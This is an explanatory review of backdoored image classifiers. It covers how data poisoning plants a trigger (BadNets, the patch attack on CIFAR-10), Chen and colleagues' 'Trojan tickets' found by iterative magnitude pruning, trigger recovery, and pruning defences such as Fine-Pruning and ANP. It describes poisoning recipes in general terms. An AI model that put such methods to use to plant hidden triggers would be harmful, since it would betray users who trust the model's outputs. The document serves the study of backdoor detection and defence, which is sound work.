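# Sparse Trojan subnetworks and lottery tickets in backdoored neural networks

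## Backdoors, pruning and lottery tickets

A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. For example, a backdoored image classifier sorts ordinary photographs about as well as a clean one, but when a small coloured square appears in the corner of a photograph, it outputs a class that the attacker chose in advance. Ordinary testing rarely exposes a backdoor because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to produce it by accident.

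Pruning removes parts of a network, usually to make it smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. Researchers have pruned backdoored networks to disable the backdoor or to find where it is. Some report small subnetworks that keep the backdoor but lose nearly all ability to do the ordinary task. Others report subnetworks that still do the ordinary task without the backdoor. These results suggest that a backdoor occupies a separate part of the network, which could be removed or isolated. Whether this is right depends on how the pruning method works and what the researchers measured afterwards.

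### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an attack that much later work builds on. In the paper's scenario, a user sends a network design and some training data to an outside company and gets back the trained weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The user accepts the network if it is accurate enough on images held back for testing. A dishonest company cannot change the design, but it can poison the training data. It copies some randomly chosen training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, gives them a label it chooses, and trains on the enlarged set.

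Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained network, so a user who checks only ordinary digits would have no reason to reject the backdoored one. When the trigger was added, at least 99.91% of digits received the attacker's label.

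The experiments on pruning mostly use photographs. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of them, with ten classes, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quarantine*, put a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in the upper right corner, poisoned 1% of the training images and directed them all to one target class. That comes to 500 images, with a patch that covers 25 of the 1,024 pixels in each. A stamped image is

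$$x' = (1 - z) \odot x + z \odot \delta,$$

where $x$ is the original image, $z$ is a grid with ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere, $\delta$ holds the colours of the patch, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry.

Training then looks for weights $\theta$ that make the total error small over both kinds of image:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell\big(f(x;\theta),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f(x';\theta),\, y_t\big).$$

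Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the network's output, $y$ the true class, $y_t$ the target class and $\ell$ a penalty for wrong outputs. A network that ignored the patch would get most of the 500 stamped images wrong, because a stamped ship or frog is labeled as the target class. A network that always output the target class would get about nine tenths of the other images wrong. The total penalty is small only if the network outputs the target class for stamped images and the true class for the rest. Standard training usually finds weights that do this without further help from the attacker, although Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size or batch size in some runs.

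Backdoor attacks have many variants. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, includes experiments in which the attacker poisons between 0.1% and 10% of the training set. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) distinguishes dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker changes the labels as above, from clean-label attacks, in which the labels stay true. Chen and colleagues also study a clean-label attack, in which the attacker distorts images of the target class until their usual features become unreliable, and then adds the patch. The distortion makes the patch easier to learn than those features.

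### Three measurements

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. For CIFAR-10, the *BackdoorBench* experimenters got 93.65% from one common network that they trained without any poison. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's output. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) defines it over the set $D_{\text{nt}}$ of test images whose true class is not the target:

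$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in D_{\text{nt}} : f(T(x)) = y_t\}|}{|D_{\text{nt}}|},$$

where $T$ stamps the trigger on an image. The restriction to other classes matters. Chen and colleagues divide by all test images, and one in ten CIFAR-10 test images belongs to the target class to begin with. On that count a good network with no backdoor at all would have an ASR of nearly 10%.

Attack papers commonly report these two numbers, which are enough for a network that works well. Once pruning has ruined the clean accuracy, one also needs the untriggered target rate, the share of ordinary images that get the attacker's output without a trigger. The formula above gives this rate when $x$ replaces $T(x)$. A network with a clean accuracy of 93.65% misclassifies 635 of the 10,000 test images, so at most 635 of the 9,000 images from other classes, or about 7%, can land in the target class. At a clean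 accuracy of 10%, the untriggered target rate can be anything up to 100%.

The table gives rough values for four hypothetical CIFAR-10 networks. Mistakes are assumed to be spread evenly over the classes, except in the network with a constant output.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ASR | Untriggered target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Backdoored | 94% | 100% | 1% |
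| Outputs the target class for every image | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Detects the trigger, otherwise guesses at random | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The network with a constant output contains no trigger detector, but it has the same clean accuracy and ASR as the network that does. This matters in practice because one heavily pruned network in Chen and colleagues' paper, which they call a winning Trojan ticket, has a clean accuracy of 11.38% and an ASR of 94.49%, and those two figures alone fit either description. The five metrics that *BackdoorBench* offers for evaluating defences do not include the untriggered target rate.

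Robust accuracy, one of the five, is the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly, and it is useful when the aim is to remove a backdoor. It can stay low even when the ASR has dropped to zero, because a damaged network may classify a triggered image of a ship as a frog, which is neither the attacker's target class nor the correct one.

### Masks and sparsity

Pruning a network means multiplying its weights $\theta$ elementwise by a mask $m$, a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each weight. The pruned network, or subnetwork, is $f(x;\, m \odot \theta)$. For example, if four weights are 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2 and the mask is 1, 0, 1, 1, the subnetwork has the weights 0.8, 0, 0.3 and −1.2. The remaining weights keep their values unless retraining changes them.

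A mask can also apply to larger units. A neuron combines many outputs of the previous layer into one, using a separate weight for each. In convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, the corresponding unit is a channel, which is the output of a small grid of weights, called a filter, that slides over the image. When Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) write about pruning a neuron in *Fine-Pruning*, they mean removing a channel. In the digit classifier that Gu and colleagues attacked, each filter in the second convolutional layer has 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 weights, so one zero in a mask over channels removes all 400. In language models, researchers often mask attention heads, parallel units within a layer that carry information from one position in the text to another.

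Whether a mask applies to neurons or to individual weights affects what an experiment can find. Suppose that one neuron helps to recognise both ships and the trigger. A mask over neurons must keep or remove the whole neuron, but a mask over weights can remove only some of its connections, and may therefore separate two functions that look inseparable at the level of neurons.

Sparsity is the share of weights removed, though usage varies in the literature. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, use the word for the share kept, so their 21% corresponds to a sparsity of 79%. At extreme sparsities, it helps to count the remaining weights. ResNet-20, a small image classifier common in this literature, has about 274,000 weights, of which about 137 remain at 99.95% sparsity.

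### Iterative magnitude pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis

To build the mask, Frankle and Carbin remove the weights with the smallest absolute values. They do this in rounds, each of which includes a complete training run. The following steps show the procedure for ResNet-20 at the common rate of 20% per round.

1. Give all 274,000 weights random starting values $\theta_0$ and save a copy.
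2. Train the network to the end.
3. Rank the trained weights by absolute value and set the mask to zero for the smallest 20%, which removes 54,800 weights.
4. Reset the remaining 219,200 weights to the values they had in $\theta_0$.
5. Train those weights alone, remove the smallest 20% of them (43,840), reset the rest, and continue in the same way.

After $n$ rounds, $0.8^n$ of the weights remain, which is 80% after one round, 64% after two, 51% after three, about 11% after ten and about 1% after twenty. Reaching 99.95% sparsity takes 34 rounds. Frankle and Carbin also tried pruning to the desired size in a single step, which takes much less computation, but pruning over repeated rounds produced smaller subnetworks that still trained well.

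The pruning rule selects weights by size alone, regardless of what they do. Each round also retrains the surviving weights. If the training data contain stamped images, these weights can learn the trigger in any round, so a backdoor found in the final subnetwork may not have been in the same weights in the original network.

Engineers had long been able to remove over 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy, but the resulting small network usually did worse when they trained it from new random values. Frankle and Carbin devised the procedure to investigate this. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone from its original starting values, reaches at least the full network's test accuracy in at most as many training steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its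 starting values were lucky.

Their main control, which supports the emphasis on luck, kept the mask of a winning ticket but gave its weights new random starting values. In a small digit classifier, winning tickets matched the full network's accuracy up to about 97% sparsity, while the copies with new values began to fall behind at about 79%. The pattern of connections alone therefore does not explain the winning tickets' accuracy.

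In deeper networks, including the standard ResNet-20 and VGG-16 classifiers for CIFAR-10, resetting the surviving weights to their starting values does not produce subnetworks that match the full network. Weight rewinding solves this by resetting them to values from slightly later in training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that, for ResNet-20, a point about 0.8% of the way through training was late enough.

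The lottery ticket hypothesis is about which subnetworks can be trained, not where a trained network stores what it has learned. A winning ticket at its starting values is untrained and cannot yet classify anything; its advantage appears only after training. Frankle and Carbin checked whether the starting values of winning tickets were already close to their final ones, and found that these weights moved further in training than the others did. They also conjectured, but did not test, that ordinary training of a full network finds and trains a well-initialised subset of its weights, which would more closely connect the question of which subnetworks can be trained with that of where learning is stored.

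### Sufficient, necessary and separate

To say that a backdoor "is in" a subnetwork can mean at least three things.

A subnetwork is sufficient for the backdoor if it produces the backdoor on its own. This can be tested by removing the rest of the network, without further training, and checking that the ASR stays high while the untriggered target rate stays low.

A subnetwork is necessary if the backdoor fails without it. The test is to remove the subnetwork from the full network and check that the attack success rate (ASR) collapses, and that removing a random set of weights of the same size does not have this effect.

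The subnetwork is separate if clean behaviour does not depend on it. The test again removes the subnetwork from the full network, but now checks that clean accuracy stays the same.

None of these claims implies another. If a network contains two detectors for the same patch, each may be sufficient and neither is necessary. First-layer weights that pass on colour information may be necessary for both the backdoor and every ordinary class, so they would not be separate from the clean task. Even a very small sufficient subnetwork may consist of weights that the clean task also relies on. The condition about further training also matters, because a high ASR after retraining a subnetwork on poisoned data shows that the subnetwork can learn the backdoor, but not whether it held the backdoor before.

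When Gu and colleagues introduced the backdoor attack, they already presented the backdoor as separate. They drew two networks side by side, one to classify the image and one to detect the trigger, with a final layer that merges their outputs. Their attacker cannot add a second network and has to fit the detector into the weights of the first. They found first-layer filters in the digit classifier that appeared dedicated to the trigger, but in a traffic-sign detector they found only groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active when the trigger was present.

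Liu and colleagues took such neurons, which are dormant on clean images, as a sign that backdoor attacks use spare capacity in the network. In the same paper, however, they built an attack that concentrates clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons, so the two are not always separate. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, lists some attacks that write a trigger into particular weights or subnetworks and others that spread its effect over many layers. Whether backdoors produced by ordinary training on poisoned data occupy parameters that the clean task does not use is still an empirical question.

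## How pruning produces a Trojan ticket

The most direct evidence that a very small subnetwork can keep a backdoor comes from Chen and colleagues, who used iterative magnitude pruning with poisoned training data. Earlier researchers had pruned backdoored networks and then retrained them on clean images. Chen and colleagues objected that retraining on clean images may itself weaken a backdoor, so these experiments mix its effect with that of pruning. In their set-up, the person who prunes has only the training data, which may be poisoned, and does not know the trigger, the target class or whether an attack took place.

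### From poisoned data to a ticket

Their main test case is ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 500 stamped images in the training set. They prune 20% of the remaining weights per round, as Frankle and Carbin did, but they train on the poisoned data in every round and reset the surviving weights to their values at epoch 3 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). After 33 rounds, 174 weights remain, and after 34 rounds, 139 remain, a sparsity of 99.95%.

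In the last round, Chen and colleagues skip the reset, so the surviving weights keep their trained values. They call the result, $m \odot \theta$, a Trojan ticket. Unlike Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets, it is a trained network, but it has not been retrained since the last pruning step removed a fifth of its weights.

They then copy the ticket and fine-tune the copy by training it for $k = 10$ more steps on the same poisoned data. The copy, $m \odot \theta^{(k)}$, has the same mask as the ticket and slightly different weights.

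This procedure requires the poisoned training data and the weights from epoch 3. Someone who received only the finished weights, like the user in Gu and colleagues' scenario, would have neither. The procedure suits someone who trains a network on data from an untrusted source and has the resources to train it 34 times.

### The Trojan score

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the ASR, and therefore cannot tell which ticket in the series has kept a backdoor. Chen and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only the training data. It uses linear mode connectivity, which compares two trained networks of the same design by moving in a straight line from the weights of one to the weights of the other. Every point on the line is a set of weights, and so a network whose error the defender can measure. A rise in error along the line is called an error barrier. *Simultaneous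 linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) counts two networks as linearly connected if the barrier is below a threshold, typically the noise in the measurement.

Interpolating between the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. For example, a toy network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the output $a \cdot b \cdot x$ outputs $x$ when the weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Halfway between them, at (0, 0), it always outputs zero.

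Let $\mathcal{E}(\phi)$ be the error of a network $\phi$ on the training data. Chen and colleagues first find the highest error on the line between two networks:

$$e_{\sup}(\phi_1, \phi_2) = \max_{\alpha \in [0,1]} \mathcal{E}\big(\alpha \phi_1 + (1-\alpha)\phi_2\big).$$

The Trojan score is this maximum for the ticket and its fine-tuned copy, minus the average error of the two:

$$S_{\text{Trojan}} = e_{\sup}\big(m \odot \theta,\; m \odot \theta^{(k)}\big) - \frac{\mathcal{E}(m \odot \theta) + \mathcal{E}(m \odot \theta^{(k)})}{2}.$$

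(On their project page, Chen and colleagues print the formula with minus signs in place of the plus signs, apparently by mistake, since the line would then miss the fine-tuned copy.)

Suppose the ticket has an error of 89%, the copy has 85%, and the worst network between them has 91%. The score is then 91 minus the average of 89 and 85, which is 4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues compute this score for each ticket along the pruning path and call the highest-scoring one the winning Trojan ticket. They reason that without an attack, the ticket, the copy and every network between them should have about the same error, so the score should be about zero. With an attack, a few steps of fine-tuning should change the ticket's behaviour considerably.

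There are several problems with this reasoning. The score can be positive without any barrier. If the error in the example fell steadily from 89% to 85% along the line, the worst point would be the ticket itself, and the score would be 89 − 87 = 2 points. In general,

$$S_{\text{Trojan}} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\mathcal{E}(m \odot \theta) - \mathcal{E}(m \odot \theta^{(k)})\big|.$$

This makes little difference for two fully trained networks with nearly equal errors. But a Trojan ticket has just lost a fifth of its weights, and ten steps of training may repair some of the damage whether or not the network has a backdoor.

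The expectation of a zero score for clean data is also based on results for much more accurate networks. Chen and colleagues rely on Frankle and colleagues' finding that sparse networks from iterative magnitude pruning can be linearly connected. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* shows that for networks from two successive rounds of pruning to be connected this way, both must be "matching", meaning as accurate as the full network, and a ticket that classifies 11% of images correctly is far less accurate than that.

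The stamped images also have little effect on the score. They make up 1% of the training data in the standard attack, so if the error is the share of misclassified images, they can contribute at most one percentage point, and anything above that must come from ordinary images. The score therefore mainly measures how unstable the ticket's clean behaviour is, and any connection with the backdoor must be empirical. Chen and colleagues offer a partial explanation, observing that winning Trojan tickets usually lie in sharp minima, where small changes to the weights raise the error quickly.

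One could instead measure the barrier on triggered images, but this requires knowing the trigger. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) uses known triggers to plot the backdoor error (one minus the ASR) along lines between backdoored networks and copies "purified" by various defences. All the purified networks had clear barriers between them and the backdoored one. Unlike the Trojan score, these barriers concern the backdoor directly.

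The score works fairly often as an empirical detector. Chen and colleagues ran the search ten times for each of several numbers of fine-tuning steps, and concluded that seven or more steps are probably enough to identify the winning ticket for the coloured patch. With the clean-label attack, the score failed to locate the winning ticket accurately in three of ten runs, even with sufficient fine-tuning. On unpoisoned data, it wrongly indicated a peak in the ASR in two of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to establish an error rate. For two false alarms in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 56%.

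### The pruning curve

The pruned networks keep both their clean accuracy and their backdoor up to about 90% sparsity, which takes ten or eleven rounds of pruning and leaves some 27,000 weights. After that, clean accuracy drops much faster than the ASR, which stays higher throughout. Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoor features are "significantly more stable against pruning than benign features".

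However, a network needs to compute far less to recognise one fixed patch in one fixed corner than to tell ten kinds of animals and vehicles apart, so clean accuracy would probably fall first even if both tasks used the same weights.

With further pruning, clean accuracy and ASR both fall to a low level. Then, at a particular sparsity, ASR surges while clean accuracy remains low. The subnetwork at this sparsity is the winning Trojan ticket. For the coloured patch, which Chen and colleagues call the RGB trigger, the ticket has 99.95% sparsity, a clean accuracy of 11.38% and an ASR of 94.49%. For a grey patch, ASR peaked at over 99.97% sparsity, which leaves fewer than about 82 weights.

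So few weights can carry a signal through twenty layers because ResNet-20 has shortcut connections, which pass the input of a group of layers around that group. Information can therefore reach the output even where nearly all the weights in between are zero. Most of the network's weights sit in roughly 30,000 small grids of 3 by 3. In the ticket for the coloured patch, at most 139 of these grids still contain a weight.

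The surge is harder to explain. Each mask in the series keeps only some of the weights kept by the previous one. If the backdoor had been in the last 139 weights all along, the ticket with 174 weights would have contained it too, so its ASR should also have been high. The additional 35 weights might interfere with the backdoor, or the weights might take on a different function each time they are trained. The surge may also not involve a trigger detector at all. A network that can no longer tell images apart may assign nearly all of them to the same class, and this class may change from one round to the next. The ASR jumps to nearly 100% whenever it is the target class.

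### Whether the ticket responds to the trigger

The winning Trojan ticket's clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) are close to those of a network that outputs the target class for every image. Its ASR is below 100%, so it cannot be exactly such a network, but it could be close to one. Its clean accuracy gives only a wide range for how often it outputs the target class on images without the trigger.

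The ticket classifies 1,138 of the 10,000 ordinary test images correctly. For the upper limit, suppose that it gets all 1,000 images of the target class right by outputting that class, gets 138 images from other classes right, and assigns the remaining 8,862 to the target class. The untriggered target rate is then

$$\frac{8{,}862}{9{,}000} \approx 98.5\%.$$

Dividing by all the test images, as Chen and colleagues do for the ASR, gives an upper limit of (1,000 + 8,862) / 10,000 ≈ 98.6%. The lower limit is zero, which would occur if all 1,138 correct answers were for images from other classes and the ticket never output the target class without the patch.

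A network that ignores the patch can even reproduce both published figures. Suppose it assigns 9,449 of the 10,000 test images to the target class, with or without the patch, including all 1,000 that belong there. Its ASR, counted over all images, is then 94.49%. If it correctly classifies 138 of the other 551 images, or about one in four, its clean accuracy is 11.38%. This network can still recognise some ordinary images, but it has no backdoor.

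The poisoned data also make the target class the best choice for a network that gives every image the same label. If the 500 stamped images come evenly from all ten classes, 5,450 training images carry the target label and 4,950 carry each of the others. A network that always outputs the target class is wrong on 89.1% of the training images, and one that always outputs any other single class is wrong on 90.1%. Training therefore pushes a network that has lost its other abilities slightly towards the target class. This does not happen in the clean-label attack, because every class keeps its 5,000 images.

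Chen and colleagues report the ticket's clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR), but not how often it predicts the target class on inputs without the trigger. That rate would show whether the ticket predicts the target class for almost every input. Their experiments on recovering the trigger provide indirect evidence.

### Recovering the trigger from the ticket

Trigger recovery, or trigger inversion, is the attempt to work out which patch would activate a backdoor in a given network. *Neural Cleanse* introduced the approach that Chen and colleagues build on. For each possible target class, the method searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign a set of images to that class. In a clean network, this patch should be fairly large for every class. If the patch for one class is much smaller than the others, this suggests a backdoor targeting that class.

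The search adjusts the position $z$ and the colours $\delta$ of the patch so as to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_{\text{atk}}(x'(z,\delta);\, \phi,\, t)\big] + \gamma\, h(z,\delta).$$

Here $x'(z,\delta)$ is an image with the patch on it, $\phi$ is the network and $t$ is the candidate class. The penalty $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is large when the network does not output $t$, and $h$ is large when the patch is big or ragged. The constant $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. The size of a patch is the sum of the entries of $z$. It need not be a whole number, because each entry can take any value between zero and one during the search.

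Recovering a trigger usually requires clean photographs. Chen and colleagues used 100 images of random noise instead, so their recovery is "free" in the sense that it needs no clean data. They ran the search on the full backdoored network and on the winning Trojan ticket. To score a recovered trigger, they reduced it to the size of the real one (25 pixels for CIFAR-10), stamped it on test images and measured the attack success rate (ASR).

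For the coloured patch, the trigger recovered from the full network had an ASR of 48.0%, and the one recovered from the ticket had an ASR of 99.6%. The search found the correct target class in both cases. The table gives results for other attacks, networks and datasets. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Restricted ImageNet has larger photographs in nine classes.

| Network, data and attack | ASR of trigger from full network | ASR of trigger from ticket |
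|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, coloured patch | 48.0% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, grey patch | 71.4% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, clean-label | 9.6% | 99.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, coloured patch | 33.6% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, coloured patch | 13.0% (wrong class) | 81.8% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10, coloured patch | 13.7% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100, coloured patch | 13.8% | 98.7% |
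| ResNet-18, Restricted ImageNet, coloured patch | 9.8% (wrong class) | 98.7% |

The ticket does better in every row, though for different reasons. On Restricted ImageNet, the full network also yields a trigger for the true target class, with an ASR of 97.7%. The search failed there because it found a much smaller patch for another class. Chen and colleagues also tried WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a patch. After they removed a noise component from the attack, the trigger recovered from the full network had an ASR of 40.1%, and the one from the ticket had an ASR of 96.71%. With the noise, recovery failed on both networks.

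The meaning of these percentages depends on which network the recovered triggers were tested on, which Chen and colleagues do not specify. If it was the full network, an ASR of 99.6% for a trigger recovered from the ticket would be strong evidence that the ticket holds information about the original backdoor. If it was the ticket itself, the figure has the same weakness as the 94.49%, because any patch gets a high ASR on a network that outputs the target class for nearly every image. The instructions for their code tell the user to pass a single model file to the script that recovers the trigger. This would fit testing each trigger on the network it was recovered from, but does not prove it.

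The results for other subnetworks suggest that each trigger was tested on the network it came from. Chen and colleagues also ran the search on tickets with both low clean accuracy and a low ASR. For the coloured patch, such a ticket yielded a trigger for the wrong class that sent 58.5% of test images to that class. For the clean-label attack, the trigger was also for a wrong class and sent 64.3% of images there. A 25-pixel patch derived from a ruined network is unlikely to have such an effect on the intact network, but it could easily have it on the ruined one, which may favour that class anyway.

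On Restricted ImageNet, a trigger recovered from a ticket of this kind had an ASR of 99.6% for the wrong class, although the patch there is 64 by 64 pixels and covers much more of the image's important content. A recovered trigger can therefore have a very high ASR in a network where the real backdoor no longer works.

The sizes of the recovered patches are better evidence. If the ticket already sent the noise images to the target class, the penalty on size would shrink the patch to almost nothing. The patch from the ticket had a size of 29.8, close to the 25 pixels of the real trigger, while the one from the full network had a size of 78.7. A network might treat noise images and photographs differently, but when Chen and colleagues repeated the search with clean photographs, the patch from the ticket still had a size of 28.3 with ten photographs and 40.4 with a hundred. The ticket is therefore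 unlikely to output the target class for all ordinary images.

An experiment on clean data also suggests that extreme pruning does not always produce a network that favours one class. If it did, that class should need only a tiny patch, with or without an attack. In a heavily pruned network that Chen and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, the patches for the ten classes ranged in size from 240 to 476, and none was unusually small.

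The ticket most plausibly responds to something like the trigger, but how selectively is unclear. Even if a ticket sent 60% of ordinary images to the target class, the search would still find a patch that sent the other 40% there. The patch sizes also vary inconsistently. For DenseNet-100, the patch from the ticket was about ten times as large as the one from the full network (67.8 against 6.4), although its ASR was higher.

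A working patch also need not be the planted one. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* that backdoors can exist in networks nobody attacked, because a network may respond strongly to some pattern by accident. The coloured patch's correct target class and similar size make such an accident less likely, but comparing the recovered pixels with the planted ones would be a more direct test.

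### What the mask contributes

Chen and colleagues believe that the pattern of sparsity, and therefore the mask, plays a significant part in capturing the backdoor. They base this on a comparison of pruning methods. Repeated magnitude pruning, single-step magnitude pruning, and SNIP, which ranks weights by how strongly the loss depends on them, all produced winning Trojan tickets, while random pruning did not.

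The failure of random pruning has a simpler possible cause. The first layer of ResNet-20 has 3 × 16 × 3 × 3 = 432 weights, and everything the network computes about an image has to pass through them. If one removes 99.95% of all weights at random, the probability that none of the 432 survives is

$$0.9995^{432} \approx 81\%.$$

The network then gives the same output for every image. If Chen and colleagues pruned the first layer along with the others, their random tickets would mostly have failed for this reason, and the comparison is weak evidence about backdoors in particular. A fairer control would randomly choose which weights to keep within each layer, keeping as many per layer as the winning ticket does.

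The same result is some evidence that the peak in ASR does not come from networks predicting the same class for every input. Randomly pruned networks should also collapse to a single class, and the poisoned labels should push them towards the target class. If that were enough to produce a high ASR, random pruning would have produced apparent winning tickets.

In its standard form, SNIP ranks the weights of an untrained network and removes most of them before training starts. The full network is never trained, so any backdoor in the subnetwork must be learned after pruning. SNIP's success therefore shows that a very sparse network can acquire a high ASR in training, but not that pruning isolates an existing backdoor.

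The size of the pruning step also matters, since steps of 10% and 20% per round led to winning Trojan tickets but steps of 40% did not. Chen and colleagues suggest that 40% is too aggressive to preserve the backdoor. This is hard to reconcile with their success in a single step, which removes far more at once. The peak may instead be so narrow that large steps skip it, since going from 99.92% to 99.97% sparsity takes about four rounds at 20% per round but only two at 40%. The peak may also depend on details of the particular run. The number of training runs differs too, because reaching 99.95% sparsity takes about 72 rounds at 10% per round, 34 at 20% and 15 at 40%.

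The clearest evidence on the role of the mask comes from the fine-tuned copy, which has the same mask as the ticket and differs only in its weights, changed by ten steps of training. Its ASR is lower, so the mask alone cannot account for the backdoor, and the values of the remaining weights matter at least as much. Surprisingly, further training on poisoned data weakens the backdoor, even though the stamped images should still reinforce it. One explanation is that 99% of the training images are ordinary, so the first few steps mostly improve the ticket's response to those. If the ticket favours the target class, these steps would also reduce that preference and lower the ASR.

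Frankle and Carbin's control for winning tickets could help to separate the effect of the mask from that of the weights' original values. One would keep the mask, give the remaining weights new random values and train them on the poisoned data. If only the original values led to a high attack success rate, the mask alone would not be enough. If the new values did too, one would still have to compare the mask with random masks that keep the same number of weights in each layer.

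### Later work

No independent replication of the pruning curve or the trigger recovery appears to have been published. The closest later work, *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025), describes a mask that removes a network's backdoor components and an inverse mask that keeps them and removes the clean ones. The inverse mask is meant to produce a subnetwork with the same property as a winning Trojan ticket, but it comes from optimisation rather than repeated magnitude pruning.

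The user of this method, like the defender in Chen and colleagues' experiments, does not know the trigger and has to construct substitutes for it. The method searches for small changes to clean images that make the original network and the inversely pruned one give the same wrong answer. Testing on both networks excludes patterns that work only because the pruned network is biased towards a certain class. This safeguard would also have been useful for the tickets.

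Testing the tickets this way would take little extra work, because Chen and colleagues have released their code for pruning and trigger recovery and a pretrained CIFAR-10 model for the coloured patch. Anyone who repeats the pruning could stamp the recovered trigger on test images and run them through the full network. The ticket's predictions on the 10,000 unstamped test images would give the missing untriggered target rate.

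## Masks that remove a backdoor and keep clean accuracy

Most research on pruning backdoored networks aims to find a subnetwork that still classifies ordinary images but no longer responds to the trigger, the opposite of a Trojan ticket. The defender usually has trained weights from an untrusted source and a small set of clean images. Without the trigger, the defender cannot measure the ASR and needs another signal to decide what to remove.

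### Activity on clean images

Liu and colleagues choose which neurons to remove based on how active they are on clean inputs. Their networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, and they call a neuron dormant when its output is zero. If a backdoor depends on neurons that stay dormant until the trigger appears, a defender can disable it without knowing the trigger by removing the neurons that clean inputs do not activate.

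The defender runs the clean inputs through the network, records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The defender stops when clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount. Liu and colleagues observed roughly three phases. Pruning first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which affects neither clean accuracy nor the ASR. It then removes neurons that only triggered inputs activate, so the ASR falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, it removes neurons that clean inputs activate, and clean accuracy falls too.

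Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoored networks. In a face recognition network, a particular pair of sunglasses made the network identify the wearer as someone the attacker had chosen. In a spoken-digit network, a noise pattern made the network classify each digit as the next one. In a traffic-sign detector, a sticky note on a sign made the network misclassify it, but not as any particular class. They stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. By then, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign result is harder to interpret because any misclassification of a sign with a note on it counts as a successful attack.

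The attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer. The removed neurons must include some that the backdoor needs, but many were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so the backdoor did not use them. A defender would need to know when the first phase ends to isolate the neurons pruned in the second, but cannot see this without the trigger. Pruning by activity can therefore disable a backdoor without showing which neurons it used.

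The full Fine-Pruning method also fine-tunes the pruned network on clean data. Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning an unpruned network often fails because training changes only the weights of neurons that some input activates, and clean inputs do not activate the backdoor neurons. The results for speech and traffic signs fit this explanation. Fine-tuning alone left ASRs of 43.5% and 92.1%, respectively, while pruning followed by fine-tuning left 2% and 28.8%. For faces, however, fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR from 100% to 0%, so that backdoor must have relied at least partly on weights that clean training can change, perhaps in earlier layers where the same neurons respond to both clean and backdoored inputs.

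### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

A dormant neuron is inactive on clean images, but a small change to its weights may activate it. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, use this to search all layers of a network. They multiply each neuron's weights and bias (a constant added to its weighted inputs) by factors close to one, chosen to increase the error on clean images as much as possible.

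Wu and Wang tried this on three ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10: one without a backdoor, one with a fixed trigger, and one with a trigger that varies from image to image. Changes of the same size caused more errors in the backdoored networks than in the clean one. The backdoored networks assigned most of the images they misclassified to the target class, although none contained a trigger.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning, or ANP, turns this observation into a rule for what to remove. Let $w$ and $b$ be the weights and biases, $m$ a mask with one entry per neuron, and $\mathcal{L}$ the average penalty for wrong outputs on the clean images. The method solves

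$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[\, \alpha\, \mathcal{L}(m \odot w,\; b) \;+\; (1-\alpha) \max_{u,v \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} \mathcal{L}\big((m+u) \odot w,\; (1+v) \odot b\big) \Big].$$

The first term keeps the pruned network accurate. In the second, the inner maximisation finds the most harmful changes $u$ to the weights and $v$ to the biases, and the outer minimisation finds the mask that best limits the harm. In the main experiments, $\epsilon$ is 0.4, so if a neuron's mask entry is 1, its weights can range from 0.6 to 1.4 times their original values. If the entry is 0, the range is −0.4 to 0.4, and the neuron can no longer be amplified. The constant $\alpha$, here 0.2, determines how much ordinary accuracy counts relative to accuracy under the worst changes.

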